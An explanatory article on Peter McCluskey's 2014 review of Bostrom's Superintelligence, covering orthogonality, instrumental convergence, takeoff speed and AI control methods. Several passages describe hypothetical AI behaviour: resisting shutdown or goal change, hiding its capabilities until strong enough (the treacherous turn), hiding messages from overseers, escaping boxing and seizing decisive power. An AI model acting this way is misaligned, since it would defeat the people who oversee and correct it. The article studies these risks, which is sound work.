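# Peter McCluskey's 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

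## The book, the reviewer and the arguments he accepted

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Bostrom asks what would happen if people built machines much smarter than themselves, and what they could do beforehand to avoid a catastrophe. Peter McCluskey reviewed the book on his Bayesian Investor Blog on 28 July 2014. He found it more thoughtful than earlier books on the risks of AI, but disagreed with a good deal of it.

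McCluskey, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as PeterMcCluskey, describes himself there as a stock market speculator with a long involvement in transhumanist communities, whose members hope to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. He subtitles his blog "Ramblings of a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator". By early 2026 he had filed 288 blog posts under book reviews and 103 under artificial intelligence.

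Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humanity, and McCluskey disagreed with Bostrom mainly about its speed. Bostrom gave substantial probability to a takeoff lasting only days, informally called "foom". McCluskey thought this implausible on the outside view, meaning a forecast from the record of similar past cases (the reference class). For the same reason, he was less inclined than Bostrom to expect a single AI to take control and form a singleton, a world in which one decision-making body holds final power. He wanted more attention paid to multipolar outcomes, in which several AIs or AI-equipped groups hold power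 and none dominates. He mostly accepted the book's arguments about the goals of AI and how people might control it.

### Bostrom's case, premise by premise

Bostrom builds his central argument over the first eight chapters. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, breaks it into premises with chapter numbers. The premises below are slightly fuller versions of those in the map.

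1. Superintelligence is possible. Several technical routes lead towards it, including ordinary AI software and whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would). Its arrival within this century is a serious possibility.
2. The takeoff may be fast. A system that is good at designing AI can improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next.
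3. The first such system may gain decisive power. With a large enough lead it could bring the Earth's resources, people included, under its control before any rival could stop it.
4. Its goals could be almost anything. This is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a final goal being what an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
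5. Most goals favour self-preservation and the gaining of resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means.
6. So the default outcome is dangerous. Bostrom calls existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction, a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. That is a weaker claim than saying it is certain.

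In *The Superintelligent Will*, which shares its title with the book's seventh chapter, Bostrom (2012) explains the orthogonality thesis by treating intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A highly intelligent agent could still want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the digits of pi. The thesis is easy to overstate, because it covers which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom also allows for minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

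One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom answers that a system could be superb at planning and yet lack whatever further faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, even if such facts exist and move any fully rational agent who grasps them. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, limited in its last two steps to agents that humans could build, directly or indirectly.

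Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means are useful for nearly any final goal. An agent is more likely to reach a future goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival. It is also more likely to reach the goal if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to resist having the goal changed (Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity). More intelligence, better technology and more raw material also help with nearly any goal, so even a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would have a use for the matter and energy that people live on.

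The Karlsruhe map attributes this tendency to all superintelligent systems "no matter what their final goals". Bostrom is more careful, writing of "many intelligent agents" and "a wide range of final goals". He also concedes that the reasoning gets complicated for an agent that may face rivals as powerful as itself. This concession matters for a reader like McCluskey, who thought a world with several powerful AIs was quite likely.

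### How far McCluskey accepted the two theses

In his review, McCluskey neither names nor argues for the orthogonality thesis or the instrumental convergence thesis. His acceptance of them is inferred from remarks he makes while discussing other points.

One such remark is about a "smiley-face maximizer". The idea comes from what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the wording of a request in a destructive way nobody foresaw. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and manipulates their facial muscles or brain chemistry. McCluskey brings up the maximizer while discussing superintelligences derived from human minds. He writes that, judging from humans who have taken over large countries, such a superintelligence would not be safe if it conquered the world, though its goals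 would be closer to his own than a smiley-face maximizer's. The comparison only makes sense if the orthogonality thesis is right that something clever enough to conquer the world could have a goal that silly.

McCluskey also asks what humans could do "to bargain for a habitable niche" in worlds with many AGIs whose values are unfriendly. People would need to bargain for living space only if the AIs had some other use for it. This is as close as the review comes to discussing instrumental convergence.

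Then there is his complaint about the term "final goal". Bostrom uses it without careful explanation, and McCluskey feared that readers who think of goals in human terms would take a final goal for something the AI might want to revise when it clashed with other goals. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), made a similar observation that same month. As far as he could tell the book never defined the term, so he supplied a definition himself: a final goal is one that everything else the agent does is tailored to achieve. McCluskey's complaint is about exposition. He takes it for granted that an AI would generally hold on to its final goal, and worries that readers will miss the point. (Bostrom does list exceptions. An agent might, for instance, adopt the keeping of promises as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.)

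McCluskey's earlier post *Our Final Invention*, a February 2014 review of James Barrat's book of the same name, strengthens the case. In it, he imagines an AGI whose goal is to output chess moves that lead to checkmate. He notes in passing that turning the planet into computing hardware might help with that, which is an example of instrumental convergence. He also suggests that people who point to changing human goals may be confusing subgoals, which do change, with a stable goal that the changes serve.

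There is strong evidence that McCluskey accepted orthogonality, at least in Bostrom's modest sense that such minds are possible. The evidence that he accepted instrumental convergence is weaker, consisting of one question in the review and a parenthesis about chess. That he objects to neither thesis is also some evidence that he accepted both, since he objects freely elsewhere in the review, for example to Bostrom's account of what the pioneers of AI believed. None of this shows how likely he thought it was that a real AGI would have a goal like the smiley-face one.

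### Control methods and the oracle question

McCluskey gave his warmest praise to the chapters on getting an AGI to do what people want. He wrote that Bostrom listed more approaches to control than McCluskey had previously considered, and clearly explained how little many of them could accomplish.

The catalogue has two main branches, capability control and motivation selection. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines capability control as restricting what an AI can do, while motivation selection tries to shape its goals. Capability control includes boxing (cutting the system off from the outside world), stunting (limiting its abilities) and tripwires (tests that shut the system down when they detect signs of danger). Bostrom also distinguishes AIs by the job people give them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while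 a sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for orders.

The limits are clearest with boxing and tripwires. *Superintelligence 13*, another of the reading group's posts, points out that they hold a superintelligence back without making it useful. Somebody less careful may meanwhile build an AI with no such restraints. Testing is vulnerable to what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In a passage of the book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Once it is capable enough, it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Until it is strong enough to get away with that, it has a reason to hide the idea, so good behaviour in the laboratory would not show that it is safe.

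People can check an oracle's answer before they act on it, which seems to avoid some of this, but Bostrom doubted whether they could check well enough. McCluskey considered a case where an oracle designs a more powerful AI and humans can't analyse the design well enough to decide, without trusting the oracle, that it is safe. He asked why humans would do any better by writing the equivalent seed AI (a starting system meant to improve itself) themselves. Bostrom also mentions that an oracle's operator might exploit it for personal advantage. McCluskey wondered why the designers of other kinds of AGI should cause less concern, since they could give their systems goals that favour themselves.

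A commenter named John answered the question about checking. He argued that a proof of safety written by an oracle is much harder to check than one written by a human, even if the two are the same length, because the checker has to look for flaws that a potentially much smarter being has hidden on purpose rather than for accidental errors.

Another commenter, Paul, was not persuaded. He replied that researchers seeking credit also try to produce the most compelling argument possible, and that other people's ability to notice mistakes keeps their work honest, while shared values play little part. He therefore saw the AI's superior intelligence as the real worry, and gave two reasons to think it manageable. First, people can limit how smart an AI is. If humans could solve a problem, a human-level AI presumably could too, and it would be no better at manipulating people than a person is. Second,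 people can use machine intelligence to help evaluate proposals as well as to write them.

Paul's reply narrows the gap that John pointed to, but it depends on two assumptions. Throttling works only if people can tell how capable a system is, and in the treacherous turn scenario the system hides its capability. Machine help with checking works only if the checker does not share the author's hidden aim. Bostrom even imagines an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way, so that engineers draw the wrong lesson and trust the next design more. However, John's distinction does not settle McCluskey's question of which approach is more feasible. An accidental error in a seed AI's goals could be as deadly as a deliberate one, and without the oracle, people would have to find it themselves.

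McCluskey seems to have stayed hopeful. In his 2018 review of Roman Yampolskiy's anthology *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, he discussed a chapter by the mathematician Olle Häggström on how to use a malicious oracle without letting it escape. He complained that Häggström worried too much about whether the oracle could hide a dangerous message in its answers, and showed little interest in the many ways of reducing the risk that such a message would persuade anyone.

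### "Do what I mean"

McCluskey endorsed what he took to be Bostrom's recommendation about an AGI's values, that designers should give it the best decision theory and have it follow the rule "do what I mean", without trying to build in a whole moral system. A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, given what an agent believes and wants. "Do what I mean" was originally a computing term for software that corrects small errors in a user's input. Here it refers to a much more ambitious goal, an AI that acts on the intention behind an instruction.

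Bostrom gives a reason for not building a complete morality into an AI. If people told an AI to do whatever is morally right, and the right action turned out to be the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the accessible universe into machinery for generating pleasant experiences. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Telling the AI to do what people mean would at least make it take human wishes into account.

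It is unclear whether "do what I mean" solves the problem or only names it. Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, doubted that the speaker really means something specific by every vague command. More likely, there is something the speaker would try to mean after a lot more thought, and an AI would have to investigate human values in general to work it out. In that case, "do what I mean" comes close to another proposal in the book, coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

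Grace also reports an objection from the blogger Alexander Kruel, who argues that designers must get an AI to behave as intended in a vast number of ways before it can outsmart humanity. He finds it unlikely that they would succeed at all of these and then fail on the goal, just as nobody would expect an autopilot to fly perfectly but consistently pick the wrong airport. Grace did not find such an autopilot so surprising. A commenter on her post explained that one might come about if a funder rewards projects whose planes do not crash and will pay for all sorts of destinations. The planes will then fly well but go anywhere.

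McCluskey had discussed this in his February review of Barrat. He could imagine an AGI that blindly follows a narrow reading of its programmed goal, but also one that works out what its authors intended. Software smart enough to take over the world might well be smart enough to handle a hard concept such as "human arbiter". But he wanted the people who found this obvious to explain how the AGI would handle the goal before it reached human-level intelligence, when it could not yet understand the concept.

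Much of the explanation has since come from large language models, which learn from enormous bodies of human writing and interpret most ordinary requests correctly without being superintelligent. This removes one obstacle to "do what I mean". Bostrom's deeper worry was that an AI could understand what people meant and still not do it. He wrote of an AI told to make people happy: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." It would go on regardless, because its final goal is the one its programmers wrote into the code, not the one they had in mind. McCluskey kept returning to proposals in the same family as "do what I mean". The *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* (2026) include a December 2024 post entitled "Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal", corrigibility being an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

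### Broad goals and narrow ones

McCluskey addressed instrumental convergence directly in his December 2018 review of the Yampolskiy anthology. One chapter reprints "The Basic AI Drives" by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, the paper that first made the argument well known. McCluskey calls it a classic that explains why a broad category of goals leads to strategies such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

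On rereading it, McCluskey thought that Omohundro had "anthropomorphised intelligence a bit" and had assumed, without saying so, that all powerful AIs would have broad goals. He changed his mind because of the work of the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued that people could assemble very capable systems from fairly specialised parts. McCluskey's example was Google Translate, whose goal extends no further than the next sentence it will produce. Normal engineering doesn't push such a system to look further ahead, and the system has little use for survival or resources.

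Drexler's and Bostrom's positions are compatible, because instrumental convergence holds for agents with far-reaching goals, and people have some choice about whether to build those. Drexler's systems have goals that cover only their immediate output, whereas Bostrom's argument for self-preservation begins with a goal that "extends some way into the future". In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips could acquire resources without limit, in order to check again and again that it had really made 32. This example doesn't rule out Drexler's approach, because the goal is small only in quantity. The agent still cares about a state of the world, and can go on caring about it indefinitely.

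McCluskey did not expect the choice to protect anyone forever. He thought Drexler's approach was worth trying even if it had only a 50% chance of producing human-level AI, because it carried little risk. He estimated that persuading researchers to stay on the safe side would take "slightly less than heroic effort", perhaps a bit more than it has taken to avoid nuclear war or contain Ebola. Even so, he thought it nearly certain that there would someday be AIs for which Omohundro's warnings are important. This is his clearest endorsement of the thesis, and it includes a condition that is not in his 2014 review.

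### Does intelligence bring better ethics?

People who doubt that orthogonality matters in practice most often argue that smarter agents will also be kinder. McCluskey discussed this argument in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a reply to the economist Scott Sumner, who had suggested that agents become more ethical with intelligence and that AI might continue the trend.

McCluskey divides the suggestion into two claims. He gives a probability of over 90% to the first, that the world will be dominated by entities that cooperate, in part because their ethical system is at least as advanced as ours. He is much less confident in the second, that humans will be among those the dominant entities cooperate with. Economic progress has fairly objective measures, such as life expectancy, but people judge the widening of the moral circle by their own current moral standards, so the trend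 would look about as good if it were only following fashion.

McCluskey suggests looking at how people treat cats and chickens. His impression is that greater human intelligence has not made people treat these animals more ethically, but that greater wealth has had a weak effect. Most people know about the ethical concerns over factory-farmed chickens, and respond mainly to the cost of acting on them. One commenter thought even this comparison was too reassuring, because humans share an evolutionary history with animals and an AI would not share one with humans.

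McCluskey's post is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which minds are possible and he is estimating which ones will come to dominate. Goals may vary without limit in principle, but he expects competition to favour agents that cooperate with one another, which qualifies the impression readers may take from the thesis. His expectation offers little reassurance to anyone whose cooperation those agents would not find useful.

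Three weeks later, in *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), he used psychopaths as a test case. They can empathise but typically choose not to unless it serves their goals, which he considered a clear reason not to expect the moral circle to expand automatically. The evidence is thin, because his statement of expert opinion comes from the AI search engine Perplexity, but his conclusion does not depend heavily on it. He wrote that uncertainty about moral progress is probably enough to bring a sensible person's probability of doom below 90%, but that to get it down to 50% or lower "you need to analyze what goals AIs are likely to be trained to follow".

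Research on current models has begun to supply that analysis, and so far it gives no reason to assume that models learn the behaviour their developers intend. *Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence* (2026), by Yang, Yan and Wang, reviews the use of large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to align models with human values and intentions. Yang, Yan and Wang report that as models grow stronger and act more independently, misaligned and deceptive behaviour is also emerging and is increasingly difficult to detect in advance. The paper surveys failures and does not estimate how often models disregard what they have understood, but its findings fit Bostrom's distinction between knowing what people meant and having that as a goal.

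## How fast AI would pass human level

Bostrom discusses the speed of the takeoff in the book's fourth chapter, which he builds around one equation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make further gains, so when it is high, a lot of work produces little improvement. Bostrom calls the equation only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities.

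At first the effort comes from people. Bostrom calls the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement the "crossover". After that, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort. Suppose for simplicity that optimization power then equals the system's intelligence *I*, that *I* starts at 1, and that time is measured in years. How long each doubling of *I* takes depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system gets smarter.

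| Recalcitrance | Growth | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1) | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years |
| Falling (1/*I*) | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 0.125 years |
| Rising (*I*) | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |

Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and in the equation intelligence becomes infinite after one year. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long. The pattern would be the same with hours in place of years, so the equation describes the shape of a takeoff but not whether it lasts days or decades.

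Bostrom's case for speed therefore depends on the details he adds. Recalcitrance might drop near human level if progress had depended on a single missing insight, if the new AI could quickly read the whole internet, or if its owners could buy it far more hardware. The work would also attract a lot more money and researchers. In his worked example, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom counts a takeoff of minutes to days as fast, one of months or years as moderate, and one of decades or centuries as slow, so even this explosive example is moderate.

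### The probability of a takeoff in days

McCluskey wrote that Bostrom gave a "vague but implausibly high probability" to AI overtaking humanity as a whole within days. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because chapter 4 gives no figure for this. Bostrom writes that a takeoff will likely be explosive, and concludes that a fast or moderate one looks more likely than a slow one. Katja Grace reports the same conclusion in *Superintelligence 6*, her chapter summary for the online reading group. Bostrom doesn't say how likely a takeoff within days is compared with one that takes months or years, so "implausibly high" is McCluskey's reading of his attitude.

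Bostrom briefly considered the outside view, noting that the nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took decades to millennia, so the base rate for anything as quick as a fast or moderate takeoff is zero. He still argued from his model that a slow takeoff was improbable. McCluskey returned to this disagreement in *AGI Timelines* (2016). The experts in Bostrom's own survey expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take decades, and McCluskey complained that Bostrom disagreed with them without giving any reason to think his approach was less biased.

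Grace didn't think the chapter's argument held up either. She thought it depended mostly on an assumption Bostrom leaves unstated, that either progress before the crossover will be explosive or the crossover will be close. She used Google as an example. If Google made finding things online 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, which would hardly speed up the next improvement. A commenter under the post questioned the idea of an AI leaping ahead by reading the internet, because it would presumably have read most of it on the way to human level, as large language models have since done.

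### Method and evidence in "AGI Foom"

McCluskey set out his own approach in "AGI Foom", three days after the review. He took his method from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock found that people who combine many rough considerations ("foxes") predict politics better than people who apply one big idea ("hedgehogs"). McCluskey had learned the same lesson from his experience with stock market models, which made him wary of any model whose conclusion could depend mostly on a single number. So he decided to use as many reference classes as he could find.

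McCluskey also measured the takeoff in an unusual way, by the time that the fastest whole brain emulation would experience. He wanted to know how much a head start would matter, and rivals who think quickly have more time to catch up. This makes his disagreement with Bostrom smaller than it looks. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience ten years while ordinary humans experienced less than four days. McCluskey could call that a takeoff of a decade and Bostrom could call it a takeoff of days, and both would be right.

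For each piece of evidence, McCluskey asked whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones, and whether the returns to effort diminish. Diminishing returns are the same as rising recalcitrance.

McCluskey began with the history of growth, which the economist Robin Hanson describes as long stretches of steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), quotes Hanson's list of jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. Hanson expected the next transition to take a few years at most. McCluskey reasoned that if AGI caused that transition, its takeoff would last a few years. On Hanson's model, he thought it more likely that AGI would cause the transition after that. In that case, he expected a takeoff that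 would be fast in calendar time but last more than a decade for the emulations living through it. He took this as only weak evidence for a slow to moderate takeoff.

Yudkowsky preferred comparisons with rarer events, such as the first self-replicating molecule and the beginning of human language. McCluskey agreed that these might be better, but he could not tell from them how fast AI would pass human level. Language, for example, may have made people smarter quite suddenly, or it may have enabled many small insights that added up over time.

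McCluskey next considered the Flynn effect, the gradual rise in average intelligence test scores over generations. Like James Flynn, he attributed it to cultural changes that freed people from concrete thinking, so it seemed to him more like a change in software than in biology. Because the rise has been steady, he took it as strong evidence for many small insights.

McCluskey's first software example was data compression that makes files smaller without losing information. The Calgary Corpus is a set of 14 files that researchers use to compare compression programs. He reported that results on it improved by 20% over the first seven years of the record he found, and by less than 2% over the four years between the last two entries.

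The rest of his software evidence came from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research, machine learning and Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver searches for variable values that make a logical formula true. Grace compared the best times on 189 SAT problems that appeared in consecutive competitions and found that the time needed fell by 19% a year. In her summary, which covers more types of problem, the figure is 5–15%.

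| Measure | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Calgary Corpus, smallest archive | September 1997 to December 2004 | 3.0% smaller |
| Calgary Corpus, smallest archive | May 2006 to July 2010 | 0.4% smaller |
| SAT solvers | 2007 to 2009 | 13% less time |
| SAT solvers | 2009 to 2011 | 36% less time |
| Some mixed integer programming (optimization) solvers | Various | About 50% less time |
| Chess programs | Four decades | About 50 rating points, perhaps half from hardware |

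McCluskey saw increasing returns in the SAT figures, but three competitions give only two intervals to compare, and the hardware changed before the last competition. Grace also warned that her optimization example had become well known because of its fast progress. McCluskey reasoned that effort in a typical field was probably growing exponentially along with the software industry, so exponential progress meant returns were neither clearly increasing nor clearly decreasing. In Bostrom's terms, that is roughly constant recalcitrance, which still gives exponential growth once an AI does the work of improving itself.

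McCluskey ranked compression first because it combined good numbers with a close resemblance to intelligence. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter had set up a compression prize to encourage AI research, and another researcher, Eric Baum, considered compact descriptions of the world an important part of intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark liked to define science as data compression. Baum expected a slow takeoff and Tegmark one of "hours or seconds", so choosing compression did not seem to favour either side. McCluskey concluded that the compression record was clear evidence against increasing returns and weak evidence against both extremes on the size of insights. He ranked the Flynn effect second. He thought the remaining evidence pointed to a moderate speed, with a lot of uncertainty, but he never converted this into a number of years.

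McCluskey did concede that he expected "an important one-time transition to faster growth" when software reached human level, because software had improved so much faster than biological intelligence. When Hanson asked him in the comments to explain, McCluskey replied that software in many fields was improving almost as fast as hardware, and that these gains came on top of the hardware gains. An AI made of many specialised modules would therefore improve faster than Moore's law (the doubling of computing power per dollar about every 18 months). If software improved exactly as fast as hardware, the two together would double capability every nine months and multiply it a thousandfold in seven and a half years, compared with a year and a half in Bostrom's illustration. McCluskey left open whether his transition would be faster or slower than the one Hanson predicted.

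### Is compression a good guide?

There is a serious case for measuring intelligence by compression. A program that can predict what comes next in a text needs fewer bits to store it. Matt Mahoney, who ran a text compression benchmark to encourage AI research, gives the example of telling a likely phrase, "recognize speech", from an unlikely one that sounds similar, "reckon eyes peach". Large language models are also trained to predict text, which makes McCluskey's choice of measure look shrewd.

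Percentage gains are a flawed measure here because a file can only get so small, so they must eventually shrink however clever the programmers are. A program that handles spelling and grammar well has already saved most of the space, and saving the little that remains may depend on understanding what the text is about. Grace similarly argued that one more percentage point of accuracy in translation software is arguably worth much more at 90% than at 30%. She warned that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by another.

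The Calgary Corpus, collected in 1987, was also already ten years old when the record McCluskey used began. Arnold and Bell's 1997 paper, *A corpus for the evaluation of lossless compression algorithms*, reported that improvements on it were already small and that there was concern that programmers were tuning their algorithms to its files.

The slowdown after 2006 also doesn't show what happens when people keep trying equally hard. The programmer Alexander Rhatushnyak set the last four Calgary records, and during the gap before the final one he was also winning the Hutter Prize. The results in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* show that the best archive of a Wikipedia extract shrank by 10% between March 2006 and May 2007, or about 9% a year. Those were early gains on a new test, and the later ones were smaller. Even so, part of what looked like diminishing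 returns on the Calgary test may have been Rhatushnyak shifting his effort to the Hutter Prize.

Compression better supports McCluskey's other conclusion, that progress takes many insights. The FAQ of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* describes the best compressors as "messy combinations of many ideas".

### Yudkowsky's and Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky had already objected to this way of arguing. He complained that people who take the outside view each choose a different reference class and get a different answer, which he called "reference class tennis". The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone online chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. The outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's, but Yudkowsky expected it to do worse on something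 that differs from all past cases more than they differ from one another.

McCluskey used many reference classes, which protects a forecaster from a single bad choice but doesn't help if all of them share the same flaw, as Yudkowsky thought they did. Yudkowsky borrowed an argument from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that a statistical pattern may break down when the conditions behind it change. Human engineers produced Moore's law while thinking at a constant speed. If the engineers themselves ran on computers, the first doubling might take 18 months, the next nine and the one after that four and a half, so computing speed would in theory become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not trust those figures, but he thought progress would speed up under those conditions.

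McCluskey answered that Lucas's argument counts against models that do not account for causes, but does little to undermine the outside view itself. He was trying to identify the underlying causes with his two questions. He also gave two examples of a general ability improving itself. Sexual selection made evolution better at selecting for intelligence, and scientists have used scientific method to improve scientific method. His reply is reasonable but incomplete, because in none of his cases could the thing doing the improving copy itself or redesign its own brain. His one-time transition allows for that difference, but he does not say how large the difference is. Yudkowsky also left the speed open, writing that the period of self-improvement might last months or years, or days or seconds.

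Hanson was on McCluskey's side of the argument. In *Irreducible Detail*, which links to "AGI Foom", he argued that minds are clever mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general. In his view, good tools take a lot of effort to find, and the architecture that organises them makes only a small difference. If so, there may be no grand theory of intelligence that one project could discover and use to get far ahead of everyone else.

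Evidence from modern AI counts against part of this. Language models do contain an enormous amount of detail, but they acquire it in bulk through training, so nobody has to build each tool separately. Architecture has sometimes made a big difference too. In experiments on the efficiency of language models, most of the gain came from one big insight among many small ones, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, and its advantage grew with the amount of computing power.

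### McCluskey's view in 2025

McCluskey's *IABIED* (2025) discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of superintelligence. He expected a takeoff fast enough that their view "won't end up looking foolish, but will look overconfident". He thought an AI that became godlike within days of reaching human level could almost certainly conquer humanity, but that conquest was unlikely if the AI took a decade to become clearly but not dramatically smarter than any human at every task. Once an AI was better than any individual at almost everything, he could easily imagine it overtaking the combined humanity of 2025 within a few more years, which is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

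In the same post he criticised an old forecast by Hanson. Hanson had asked experienced researchers at a conference on uncertainty in AI how far their field had come in twenty years. They said 5–10% of the way to human level, and he concluded that at least a century of work remained. McCluskey believed this was probably true of the research they were doing. But neural network researchers, who mostly met at a different conference, were noticing an important acceleration, and their approach surpassed the older one.

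The same criticism applies to McCluskey's favourite evidence from 2014. The Calgary record tracked the progress of programmers refining compressors by hand, while other people were developing the methods behind today's AI. McCluskey had partly recognised the problem in *AGI Timelines*, where he expected a few good approaches to make most subfields obsolete. This resembles Bostrom's scenario of a general reasoner suddenly overtaking a collection of specialised techniques, which McCluskey had judged unlikely in "AGI Foom".

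### The measurements of 2026

AI has recently improved much faster than the software in McCluskey's table. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, estimated that these horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so the group added longer ones as models improved.

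Training has also become more efficient. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a level that others have already reached falls about 60-fold a year, though the figure depends on subjective weights. By comparison, a 19% yearly cut in solving time makes a SAT solver only 1.23 times faster.

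These figures are strong evidence against using the 2014 software record to predict the speed of AI progress. They are a weaker test of McCluskey's claim about returns, because spending on AI has also soared, and progress can accelerate even if each unit of effort produces less. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a clear speed-up since the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that it might not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify.

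None of these figures measures how close AI is to Bostrom's crossover. Benchmarks for AI research mostly test software engineering and leave out other parts of the work, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. It is also unclear how much research speeds up in practice when scores rise. Bostrom's crossover depends on the contribution of the outside world too, including the companies that design and make the chips.

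So far, AI has passed through the intermediate levels openly, which counts against the version of foom in which one missing insight takes a machine from below human level to far above it. Even if the length of tasks AI can do grew tenfold each year, it would take nearly two and a half years to go from tasks that take a person eight hours to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. Someone who expects a takeoff in days can accept all of this, because they expect the explosion to begin only after the crossover. To test that view, researchers would need to know how much faster the next model arrives when AI does most of the work, and how long they would still have to wait for experiments and new chips.

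## One dominant AI or many

The speed of the takeoff matters partly because it determines how much a head start helps. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few days, the first project to reach human level can complete its takeoff before any rival begins one. If the change takes ten years, a rival who starts a few months later stays close behind. McCluskey thought Bostrom explained this link more clearly than other writers. The explanation convinced him that takeoff speed was "pretty much the only cause" of his disagreement with Bostrom over how likely a winner-take-all outcome was.

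### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects begin their takeoffs six months apart, and each takeoff multiplies capability a thousandfold at a steady exponential rate. The table compares their capabilities on the day the leader finishes.

| Length of takeoff | Rival's position | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | Has not started | 1,000 times |
| One year | Halfway through | 32 times |
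| Three years | 83% of the way through | 3.2 times |
| Ten years | 95% of the way through | 1.4 times |

With a ten-year takeoff, the rival could make up the difference by buying more hardware or copying a few ideas. The one-year case fits McCluskey's argument less well. Bostrom would call it a moderate takeoff, but the leader still ends up 32 times as capable as the rival. Ruling out a takeoff of days therefore does not rule out one dominant AI.

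A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. In the postscripts to "AGI Foom", McCluskey gave two reasons to think the lead would have to be large. First, an AI whose abilities improve unevenly will keep some weaknesses for longer, and people or simpler software might find a critical one. Second, humans rely on mental short cuts that make them quick but biased, and he knew of no reason why a human-level AI would escape the same trade-off. He therefore expected that an AI somewhat more powerful than people would still need significant improvement before it could conquer "a world of humans plus almost-human-level AIs".

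### Dominance after a slow takeoff

McCluskey suspected that anyone who expects a single winner even after a slow takeoff would wish Bostrom had analysed that case in more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, attempted such an analysis in 2019. He supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. A power thirty years ahead of everyone else during that revolution could plausibly have conquered them. In the faster version, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and technology companies quite often have leads that long. A company could protect its lead by keeping its discoveries secret.

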